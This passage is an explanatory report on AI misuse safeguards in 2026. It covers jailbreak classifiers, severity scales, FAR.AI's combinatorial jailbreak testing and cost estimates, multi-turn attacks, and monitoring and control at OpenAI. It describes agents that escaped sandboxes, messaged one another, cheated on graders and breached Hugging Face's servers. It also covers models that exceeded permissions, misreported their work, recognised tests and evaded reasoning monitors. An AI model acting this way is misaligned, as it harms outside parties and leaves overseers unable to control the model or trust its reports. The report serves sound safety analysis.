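To restore access to Fable 5, Anthropic worked with the government on a new cyber classifier aimed at the behaviour in Amazon's report. The classifier blocks that technique more than 99% of the time. In the remaining cases, Anthropic says, the model may give information that is not detailed enough to help an attacker. The tradeoff is that the classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic did not publish the size of the increase.

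The 99% figure applies to one technique that Anthropic already knew. Google's tests of Gemini showed how much less effective a defence can become when attackers adapt to it, and Anthropic gave no comparable result for attackers who revise the Amazon method. Oddly, the repair sent requests blocked by its new classifier to Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic said could find the same vulnerabilities. A person who asked for them might still have got the answer unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards intervened. If Anthropic was right about the bypass, the repair protected very little and made the product worse for programmers, though it gave the government a specific improvement to approve.

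The biology safeguards changed in the opposite direction. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, because it was no longer sure that its earlier approach of filtering only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons was enough. In one test, Mythos-class models outperformed specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, without being trained for the task. Gene therapy uses such viruses, but the same skill could help someone design a dangerous one.

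A precise classifier would have taken weeks or months longer to develop, so Anthropic released the model with a crude one and refined it afterwards. Biologists and patients had to put up with the classifier's errors, but people in other fields got the model sooner.

On 7 August Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced that an update had reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, asked experts for comments, and retrained the classifier on new data. Fable 5 could now explain a lab result or discuss symptoms without switching models.

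The filter still covers virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Opus 5 now answers those requests in place of Fable 5. Anthropic admits that this makes Fable 5 unsuitable for professional biology and drug development. It defends the restriction by saying that legitimate research can look dangerous. Making a live vaccine, for example, requires growing the germ it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from work on snake venom. A separate programme now gives verified life scientists access to Claude models with looser biology safeguards.

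Anthropic says the August update made the classifier better at telling harmless requests from dual-use ones, and that it checked that harmful and dual-use research requests would "generally" still trigger the classifier. But it published only the 85% drop in fallbacks, not the share of harmful requests caught before and after the update. Without that share, readers cannot tell how much of the drop came from more accurate classification and how much from a looser threshold.

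### A scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic concluded from the dispute that developers and governments needed a common way to describe how serious a jailbreak is. In early July it published a draft of its Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The draft scores a jailbreak on four axes:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. The top score of 4 goes to output at the level of a domain expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused.
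- Breadth is the number of different targets or tasks the technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill with language models someone needs to turn a known technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique. A public one gets full marks, and one that takes months of specialist work scores 0.

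The scores add up to an initial level: none (CJS-0), low, medium, high or critical (CJS-4). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers can't lower the initial level, but they can raise it, for example if no quick repair is possible or if the jailbreak becomes more dangerous when combined with another.

If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known it is.

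Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw made public in December 2021 in a logging program that a huge number of applications used. In two versions of the example, a jailbroken model discovers the flaw that month, and no other tool is assumed to be able to. In another, a present-day model finds it. The table applies the draft's rules to a technique that finds only this flaw.

| | December 2021 | Today |
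|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | High, because nothing else finds the flaw | 0, because every scanner finds it |
| Breadth | 0, because the technique finds one flaw | Not scored |
| Ease of weaponization and discoverability | Depend on the technique | Not scored |
| Result | Above CJS-0, and reviewers could raise it | CJS-0 |

Reviewers would have good reason to raise the 2021 result, because the draft specifically mentions new and hard-to-find critical flaws in widely used software. The model does the same thing in both columns, and only an attacker's alternatives have changed.

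Amazon's bypass would also be CJS-0 under this rule if Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is sound. Anthropic wrote the scale just after arguing that the bypass was harmless for this same reason, so some suspicion is fair. The rule still makes sense for deciding what to fix first, because blocking an answer that anyone can get elsewhere protects nobody and inconveniences legitimate users.

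The score works less well as a measure of overall danger. If ten companies' models can all be jailbroken to do the same harmful thing, each jailbreak adds nothing beyond the other nine and scores zero. None of the companies then has an urgent reason to act, and an attacker can use any of the ten models. If nine companies fixed their models, the tenth's score would rise even though its model had not changed. A government that cares about what attackers can do, rather than which company's model helped them, would need a second measure.

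### The Frontier Model Forum's version

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework. The framework is very similar to Anthropic's draft, although Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* found no confirmation that Anthropic had helped write the Forum's version. Both documents cover only cyber jailbreaks and measure them against a baseline that moves as other tools improve.

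| | Anthropic's draft, July 2026 | Forum's version 1.0, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What an attacker gains | Capability gain and breadth | Capability gain and capability scope, grouped as "severity" |
| How easily an attacker can use it | Ease of weaponization and discoverability | Ease of deployment and ease of discovery, grouped as "likelihood" |
| Top score for capability gain | 4: expert-level output with severe consequences | 3: about the same as a model without safeguards |
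| Effect of capability gain on the rest | Zero ends the scoring; otherwise the scores are added | Sets both a floor and a ceiling for the remaining scores |
| Meaning of zero gain | CJS-0, "informational" | Deal with it through platform policies and ordinary security ratings |

The ceiling is the most important change. Under Anthropic's draft, a jailbreak that adds little capability can collect points for being public and easy to use. The Forum's version limits how far those points can raise its rating. It also states that a score of zero does not mean a jailbreak is harmless or that a company can ignore it, which partly answers the objection about ten equally weak models.

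Under the Forum's definitions, a technique scores 0 for scope if it works for one specific action and nobody can adapt it, and 3 if it works without redesign in at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack, such as discovering vulnerabilities and writing malware. It scores 0 for ease of deployment if a skilled person has to steer the model throughout, and 3 if a novice can start an automated attack with little effort. It scores 0 for ease of discovery if finding it takes very heavy spending, privileged access or special infrastructure, and 3 if anyone can look it up.

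Version 1.0 is open for comments until 21 December, Kumari reports in *Explained*, and the Forum advises against relying on it before then. Capability gain will probably be the hardest score to assign, because a tester must run the same task on other models and show the results. Outsiders lacked that evidence in June, and a common scale will help with the next dispute only if developers let someone else check the evidence.

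## FAR.AI's comparison of four models' safeguards

Most figures in the earlier cases come from companies that tested their own products with their own questions and pass marks. These figures can show that a model has improved, but not whether a competitor's model is easier to misuse. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* notes that there is no agreed way to compare safeguards across models. In July 2026 FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, published its own comparison, *AI Security Leaderboard*. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) ran the same attacks on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 (newly back from its suspension), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5.

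### How FAR.AI built and scored the attacks

The researchers broke down jailbreaks, most of them publicly documented, into 67 components. Of these, 23 carry the harmful request. The rest add context around it, change the form of the text, or send a fixed follow-up message after the model's first answer. The researchers mostly rewrote the components, because companies patch the exact wording of prompts that circulate widely.

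The components allow more than 100 million valid combinations. A program drew 1,000 of them at random, and one experienced red-teamer assembled another 500 from components that had worked before. Neither set was tailored to a particular model.

The harmful requests covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Each domain had 72 requests. Half were technical questions that are dangerous in themselves, which outside experts reviewed, and half stated a harmful purpose openly. Testing every attack on every request would have taken 540,000 conversations per model, so the researchers narrowed the field in each domain:

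1. They tried each attack on 8 requests and kept it if it worked on at least 4.
2. They tried the remaining attacks on 24 other requests and kept those that worked on at least 12.
3. They ran the survivors on all 72 requests. An attack that worked on at least 75% of them counted as a universal jailbreak for that domain.

GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, judged the answers. To count as a successful jailbreak, an answer had to comply with the request, stay on the subject and contain at least half of the harmful details on a prepared list. FAR.AI's red team labelled 600 answers by hand to check the model's judgments. The model wrongly flagged 2.3% of the answers that were not jailbreaks but missed 23.6% of the real ones. Nobody checked whether the harmful instructions would have worked.

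### Results

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-guided attacks | Total | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | 448 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | 249 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |

The expert's attacks worked far more often than the random ones. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal in at least one domain, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. The totals, such as Grok 4.5's 448, count combinations, many of which share components, so the number of separate weaknesses is smaller. Both kinds of attack worked best in the same domains, which suggests that the expert mostly exploited the same weaknesses as the random attacks, but more effectively.

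The previous Anthropic and OpenAI models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also withstood every attack. In biology, the number of expert-guided universal jailbreaks fell from ten on Grok 4.3 to none on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, the number stayed about the same or rose.

The biology results are weaker evidence than the others because the judge missed a third of the real jailbreaks there. At that rate, an attack that worked on every biology request would score only about 67% and fail the 75% test. The judge may miss fewer of the answers that strong attacks produce, since ten attacks passed on Grok 4.3. The test recorded no universal jailbreaks in biology on Gemini 3.1 Pro or Grok 4.5, but it may still have missed some.

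This problem cannot explain the gap between the two pairs of models in the other domains. The researchers also screened Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at a medium reasoning level, but ran the other two models at a high level from the start. A model is usually easier to jailbreak at a medium level.

The ranking does not account for refusals of harmless requests, which matters for Fable 5 because it was still blocking almost all biology questions in July.

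FAR.AI sent the companies an unredacted report for factual corrections before publication. The public version includes no replies from them.

F5 Labs, part of a company that sells security products, has also scored some of these models and their successors. In August, it gave Fable 5 a security score of 98.01. Grok 4.5 scored lowest in that table, at 45.20, compared with 70.28 for Grok 4.3. In a later table, F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, Grok 4.7 ranked third with 93.31. If the two tables are comparable, xAI greatly improved its score within a few months, which supports FAR.AI's view that developers can fix these weaknesses with known methods.

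### How to put a price on a jailbreak

FAR.AI calculated the averages of $58 and $278 by dividing what it spent on random attacks against each model by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. This implies that it spent about $3,700 on random attacks against Grok 4.5. The figures cover what the companies charge for using their models, but not the work of building the attack tools or the risk that a company notices hundreds of questions about weapons and closes the account.

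For Grok 4.5, $58 was the average cost of a jailbreak that is universal in at least one domain. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI's announcement, claims that this amount was enough to obtain harmful information in every domain tested, but the technical report does not support that. Most of the universal jailbreaks found by random search worked in only one domain, and none was universal in biology.

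An attacker may need only one jailbreak, so Timm and colleagues also estimate the cost for someone who stops at the first success. This attacker tries each combination on 8 requests and runs the full test of 103 requests only if at least half of the 8 succeed. The estimate is roughly:

cost = price per prompt × prompts per attack × attacks tried × correction for near-duplicates

If one attack in ten passes the first check, each attack takes an average of 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 prompts instead of 103. The correction raises the attacker's estimated effort when the successful attacks are variants of one idea, because there are then fewer separate weaknesses to find.

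By this method, a universal jailbreak costs $102 to $206 on Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the domain (excluding biology). The choice of method can change which domain looks weakest. Cyber was Grok 4.5's cheapest domain by the simple average, at $24, but the most expensive of the four domains by this method, at $206. The order of the models, however, stayed the same when the researchers varied the assumptions.

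If no tested attack succeeds against a model, the number an attacker would have to try is unknown. If 1,000 random attacks all fail, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of such attacks work, by the calculation in the first section. An attacker would then need to try at least about 330 on average, and multiplying this by the cost of testing each one gives a minimum price. There is no maximum price, because these combinations may not include a universal jailbreak.

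The minimum also depends on how long the tester searched. If FAR.AI had run twice as many attacks without success, the minimum would have roughly doubled, although the model would have been no safer. Timm and colleagues report the same $14,200 minimum for Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and even Grok 4.5 in biology, so it appears to be a common limit on what the test could measure. The figure can't show which of the two strongest models is harder to break.

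FAR.AI claims a gap of more than a hundredfold, but it compares Grok 4.5's simple average with this minimum, which comes from the first-success method. When the first-success method is used for both, Grok 4.5's median across the domains is $164, and the gap between these publicly available products is still at least 87-fold.

### The Minimal Standard

FAR.AI published its Minimal Standard for Safeguards with the results. A model meets version 1.0 only if no known or easily found combination of the listed techniques reliably gets it to give usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro do not meet it.

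The researchers recommend several layers of protection, including checks on the model's reasoning and activations and separate input and output filters that consider the whole conversation. Other developers already use these methods, so a company that fails the standard has not adopted protections available to it. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems.

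Passing shows much less, because a technique that works on 70% of the requests in a domain does not count as universal, even though it would be very useful to an attacker. The standard also excludes attacks that adapt to the model's responses, because running them at this scale would cost too much. Timm and colleagues say these attacks can be particularly effective against the best-protected models, where fixed attacks stop making progress. The test is therefore least informative about Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. An AI Frontiers article co-written by a FAR.AI researcher mentions a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

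### Attackers who adapt

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that adaptive attacks defeated most of twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Gray Swan found in its December 2026 tests that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

Cisco, which sells security products, studied one form of adaptation, in which an attacker uses several turns to rephrase a refused request or build up to it gradually. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) compared these multi-turn attacks with single prompts on 15 closed models. Success rates ranged from 2.2% to 64.9% for single prompts and from 7.9% to 88.3% for multi-turn attacks, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cisco report finds no closed frontier AI model is safe* (2026). The table uses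 figures from Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026).

| Model | Single prompts | Multi-turn attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | About 18% | 73% |
| GPT-5.4 | Low single digits | Nearly 25% |
| Claude models | Low single digits | 11–16% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | Relatively high | About 8% |

Grok 4.1 Fast had the highest multi-turn rate, 88%, with its reasoning mode off. Turning the mode on cut the rate roughly in half, so a deployer can substantially change a model's resistance with one setting.

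Cisco's rates are not comparable with FAR.AI's. In Cisco's single-prompt tests, hate speech, profanity and specialised advice accounted for the most failures, and models may have much weaker safeguards for these than for weapons questions. Cisco also tested models without the extra guardrails that many deployers add.

Part of the increase may come from having more attempts. If each of seven unrelated prompts has an 18% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 75%, close to Gemini 3 Pro's multi-turn rate. To measure the effect of the conversation, a tester would have to compare it with as many separate prompts as there are turns.

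An average can also hide a large effect from one kind of attack. *APort Vault* (2026), a test of AI agents that make payments, gives results for six kinds of attack. Single-turn attacks caused 10 unauthorised transfers in 36,637 attempts, and multi-turn attacks caused 130 in 34,913, a success rate about 14 times as high. But one kind of attack accounted for 112 of the 130 transfers, and without it the ratio falls to about two, based on very few successes. Cisco itself recommends that developers publish success rates for each attack strategy, which would help readers notice such cases.

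All three Amazon models did better against multi-turn attacks than against single prompts, which is another reason not to treat multi-turn attacks as simply a harder version of the single-prompt test. A deployer needs to run both tests, just as Google's researchers found that Gemini needed testing against both old and adaptive injections.

### Vassilev's proof

Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), argues that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every attack. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) contains the proof. It was first released as a preprint, and *IEEE Security & Privacy* published the article in May 2026. According to NIST's summary, there will always be a prompt that gets an AI system to disregard its rules, and an attacker only has to find it.

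The argument has three main premises:

- Everything an AI system does is computation, so mathematical results about programs apply to it.
- A guardrail is a checker with finite rules, and it accepts a statement only if it can verify a proof of that statement.
- A policy forbids infinitely many prompts. Anyone can add a harmless sentence to a forbidden prompt and get a longer forbidden prompt.

Vassilev then adapts a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every true statement. He considers the statement "every program that outputs the prompt *x* is longer than *n* bits". Only finitely many programs have *n* bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt, so the statement is true for infinitely many forbidden prompts.

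If the checker could verify a proof of this statement for some prompt, a short program could go through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs in order and output the first prompt with a valid proof. Besides a fixed set of instructions, the program needs only the number *n*, which takes about log₂ *n* bits, or 20 bits for *n* = 1,000,000. When *n* is large enough, the program is shorter than *n* bits, yet it outputs a prompt that supposedly no program that short can output. This is a contradiction, so the checker can never verify the statement for such an *n*.

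Vassilev's conclusion that some harmful prompts will evade any policy does not follow from his proof, because the statement that cannot be proved is about the length of programs, not about whether a prompt is harmful. A rule that blocks every prompt containing the word "bomb" covers infinitely many prompts, and each one is easy to check. A guardrail that blocked everything would stop every attack with a single rule. It would be useless, and Vassilev's definition of alignment requires a system to process acceptable prompts, but his proof never uses that requirement.

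The premise about proofs also fits statistical classifiers poorly. Llama Guard and Anthropic's classifiers score a text instead of searching for a proof, and they always output a decision. A classifier fails when it scores a harmful prompt too low, and the theorem does not show that every classifier must make this error.

Two of Vassilev's observations, together with the many defences that attackers have broken, give better reasons to expect such errors than the proof does. He points out that language is ambiguous and that a request for information about breaking bank encryption could come from a historian, a student or a thief. He also notes that models now accept prompts so long that nobody could test every possible one.

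*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) presents a theorem about guardrails that decide whether an AI agent may run a program on a computer. Under the theorem, no algorithm, including a classifier, can block all programs with a given dangerous behaviour and no others. A guardrail can still block every dangerous program if it also blocks some harmless ones, for example by permitting only a short list of approved programs. Deployers must therefore choose between missed attacks and false positives.

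### Making attacks too expensive

Even if every model has a prompt that defeats its guardrails, finding that prompt can take much more effort for some models than for others. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies, who leads jailbreak testing at the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that his team broke the safeguards of every frontier model it tested, but that dedicated engineering had made the attacks much harder. He also reports that more capable models were not reliably harder to jailbreak, with differences in capability accounting for only about 10% of the variation in resistance.

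Vassilev accepts that cost is what matters in practice. His aim is a state in which "the cost of finding new exploits exceeds attackers' resources". He recommends three measures:

- Red teams search constantly for new harmful prompts before attackers find them.
- Developers keep updating the guardrails to block what the red teams discover. A prompt that defeated the old rules may fail against the new ones.
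- Organisations limit the damage from a successful attack and prepare to recover quickly.

This advice is sound even though the proof does not show what Vassilev claims. FAR.AI's results suggest that the work is worthwhile, since Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest safeguards they tested to more than a year of repeated testing and improvement. The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* reports that FAR.AI's head, Adam Gleave, had until recently been fairly pessimistic about building effective defences against this kind of misuse.

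The cost needed to deter an attack depends on the attacker. A minimum cost of $14,200 would deter a curious teenager, but a criminal group or a government could easily pay it. An attacker who finds a universal jailbreak can also share it, so later users pay almost nothing until the developer blocks it. Updating safeguards quickly therefore matters as much as making the first jailbreak expensive.

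Limits on the damage a model can do, such as those for mail and browser assistants, work best when the model takes actions. If a model gives someone usable instructions for a weapon, the developer cannot take them back, even by closing the account. Protection against that kind of harm depends much more on blocking the answer and on controls outside the model, such as restrictions on buying dangerous materials.

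## OpenAI's tests that needed safeguards of their own

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI never meant to release the main model involved, so the guardrails on its public products did not protect Hugging Face. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared such incidents to a new aircraft falling on bystanders during a test flight, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*.

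### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the test, ExploitGym, which has 898 tasks. In each task, an agent must exploit a piece of software to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI runs such tests to learn what its models can do and what safeguards they will need at release, so it gave the agents fewer safeguards than its public products have. It relied mainly on sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that should have kept the agents off the internet and apart from one another.

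The agents got past both limits, exchanging messages and beginning to look for answers on other companies' systems. Of the tasks they discussed with one another, 93% were among the 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Most of the agents had already found the right answer by cheating, but their reasoning showed that they expected the grading software to check how they had found it. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

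By OpenAI's account, the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and took full control of one. They obtained credentials for the company's messaging platform and a limited amount of private data, and they copied some private test data into a public dataset. The incident did not affect OpenAI's customer data.

Hugging Face detected the attack itself. It reported it to law enforcement and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and the company acknowledged its role two days later. Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

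OpenAI could have acted sooner. In late May, one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. The leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not realise how significant this was, and the cyber tests resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several such signs.

Anthropic has also reported that test versions of its models accessed outside platforms, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

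### Safeguards that were not running

After the incident, OpenAI tested what the missing safeguards might have done. When its researchers ran ExploitGym with ChatGPT's usual system prompt and surrounding software, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold. When the company replayed the recorded activity through its expanded monitoring system, it got an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left the sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

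The monitors probably did better in the replay than they would against a new attack, because OpenAI had improved them during its investigation at recognising the kinds of behaviour that occurred in the incident. Google's work on Gemini showed how much a defence's results can depend on whether the attack is new.

Testers have a good reason to remove some safeguards from a test of hacking ability, because they cannot measure the skill of a model that refuses the task. That reason does not apply to a monitor that does not intervene, since it leaves the score unchanged. OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's written reasoning, but it did not run them on these tests.

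OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, required safeguards during development for models at its "Critical" capability level. But OpenAI had placed no model at that level by July, so the rule did not cover the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It tightened the isolation of its research systems and required monitoring for all training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes how the monitoring works:

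1. Classifiers inspect the model's activations at every token.
2. Automated investigators examine anything suspicious, including the model's actions and the events that led to them.
3. Staff receive an alert about likely violations of critical security boundaries. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

This adds an estimated 20% to the computation for running the monitored models. Stopping whenever staff are unsure makes more sense here than in ChatGPT, because a false alarm delays a research job but does not turn away a person who needs help.

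### The September incident

On 20 September a model in training gained limited internet access and sent queries to an outside chatbot. The monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI had expected the training run to stop automatically, but it did not, and there was confusion about whether to stop it. Someone ended it by hand two and a half hours later, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos*.

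OpenAI then paused training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet.

In November OpenAI introduced Control Room, a service that authorises every request for model output in its research systems. Raj (2026) reports in *Stopped in 35 secs* that a job loses access to the model within 35 seconds of an order to stop it. If Control Room fails, the system refuses all requests.

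The 35 seconds begin only after a person or a monitor decides to stop the job. In September, most of the delay came before that decision, so a faster switch alone would not have prevented it. The monitoring system can now order the stop itself in serious cases. OpenAI has not published independent test results for Control Room or said how often false alarms have stopped jobs, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*.

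### From research to release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes a programme covering a model from training onwards. The company organises its protections into four layers and discusses sandboxing, monitoring, alignment and system-level controls. Alignment here means how reliably the model itself acts as its developer and users intend. System-level controls are limits and checks around the model, including the kinds of guardrail described in earlier sections.

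| Stage | Use of the model | Access | Protections OpenAI emphasises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Training, testing and experiments | Sandboxes, with no live internet access during frontier training | Sandboxing and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Practical work by OpenAI employees | Can include the wider internet, Slack, code and internal systems | Alignment, system-level controls and live monitoring |
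| External deployment | Work for people and organisations outside OpenAI | Depends on the product and the user's settings | Alignment and system-level controls, with monitoring in most settings |

Early in training, OpenAI has little evidence of how a model will behave, so it restricts what the model can reach. A useful assistant needs access that a model in training doesn't. For example, an employee who wants help with a company codebase has to let the model into it, and safety then depends more on how the model uses that access.

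Before a model can move to the next stage, it needs a safety review of whether its safeguards are sufficient for its abilities and access. OpenAI also now red-teams its research sandboxes as well as the products it sells. Teams of its strongest models continuously attack the sandboxes, trying to reach the internet or communicate with agents they should be isolated from.

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published by OpenAI on 20 July, reported that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks had revealed failures that earlier tests missed. According to Transformer, the model in one case posted benchmark results publicly after OpenAI had told it to keep them private. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to design new tests.

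### Codex on a user's computer

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, shows how the layers work after release. *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026) explains that Codex runs commands on the user's own machine, within user-controlled limits on file and network access.

Suppose a programmer asks Codex to fix a bug and allows it to change files only in the project's folder. Codex can edit the code and run tests there without asking. To change a file elsewhere, it needs approval from the programmer or from Auto-review, a separate agent that allows or denies actions outside the sandbox. If a file in the project contains a prompt injection, limits on network access can still stop Codex from sending the code to an outsider.

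OpenAI reports that Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often with Auto-review than when a person approves each action. Auto-review approves about 99% of the actions it examines, but this figure does not measure how many dangerous actions it lets through. OpenAI says Auto-review catches "many of the actions humans would want stopped", so it may miss some.

The limits also do little to prevent bad work inside the permitted folder. Codex could delete the wrong file there, or report that a test had passed when it had failed. Removing its access to the folder would prevent the first error but also make the repair impossible. So the programmer has to rely partly on the model's alignment, and should keep a backup and check the work.

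### Releasing GPT-6 Astra and withholding GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Some cybersecurity customers received it first, and other paying customers were due to get it later, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*.

Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at the Critical level for cybersecurity, which means that with suitable tools it can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. In a test of turning known flaws into working exploits, run without the usual safeguards, Astra scored 100% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5%. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new Astra model can code better* reports that the widely available version can review code for security problems but refuses more advanced requests, such as writing a demonstration exploit.

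OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but said on 28 September that it had shelved the release. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes exceeded its permissions without checking first, and in some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done.

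These faults are much harder to contain with a guardrail than GPT-6 Astra's hacking skills. A classifier can look for requests to write exploits, but a model can exceed its permission during any task, even tidying a spreadsheet. A guardrail would need information about what the user had authorised to recognise this. If the model also reports its work inaccurately, the user lacks the information needed to notice the problem.

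A guardrail such as Auto-review might still block many of the unauthorised actions, but it checks actions one at a time, so it cannot show that a model is too unreliable to sell. Tests across many tasks can give a company grounds to withhold the model before customers depend on it. In April 2025, OpenAI released its sycophantic GPT-4o update despite some testers' doubts and withdrew it only after it had affected users.

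Withholding a model from release protects customers, but the model can still harm outsiders while it runs inside the company. Rai mentions an experimental OpenAI model that accessed an Australian health system database. A developer therefore needs working containment and monitoring before starting the tests that inform its release decision.

OpenAI did not return to GPT-6.1 Astra. Bloomberg reported that the company released a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* calls it the company's new frontier model and lists input and output prices 20% lower than GPT-6 Astra's.

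According to the new model's system card, which the blogger thezvi quotes at length in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model does about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but is more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reports on its work. A similar fault was one of the reasons OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. Because the comparison is with GPT-6 Astra, it does not show how much OpenAI improved on GPT-6.1 Astra.

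### Who checks OpenAI's evidence

OpenAI chooses the tests, sets the standard and decides whether a model has met it. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation. Outsiders cannot tell how far the model fell short, or whether GPT-6.2 Astra met the same standard, without seeing that standard and the test results.

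Under the *Preparedness Framework*, a group of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The November programme adds reviews between stages, but OpenAI and its foundation still make the judgements.

OpenAI also requires an approved safety case for research jobs in which models act as agents. A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that the planned work is safe enough. In September, OpenAI described safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The training guidelines OpenAI published that month did not cover internal or external deployment.

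Commercial pressure makes self-assessment less reliable. OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion when it released GPT-6.2 Astra, days before Anthropic's expected stock-market debut. OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra is evidence that its process can produce an unwelcome result, but not that the company applies the same standard every time.

The tests may also become less informative. According to the system card, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra did. A model that behaves better under test could pass a safety review and then act differently once deployed. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. thezvi expects such monitoring to lose most of its value where it matters, but accepts that monitors that see both reasoning and actions can still catch particular attempts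 at sabotage or escape.

Outside evaluators can see some of this evidence if OpenAI cooperates. The research groups METR and Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour in the Hugging Face incident and published their own report. The security firm CrowdStrike helped OpenAI check its account, but all of this work came after the damage. A tester with an ordinary customer account can attack a released model, as FAR.AI did, but cannot examine a withheld model or the sandbox around a training run. Outside evaluators would need access to the model and the sandbox beforehand to judge whether a test is safe to start, and the authority to publish an unfavourable finding.
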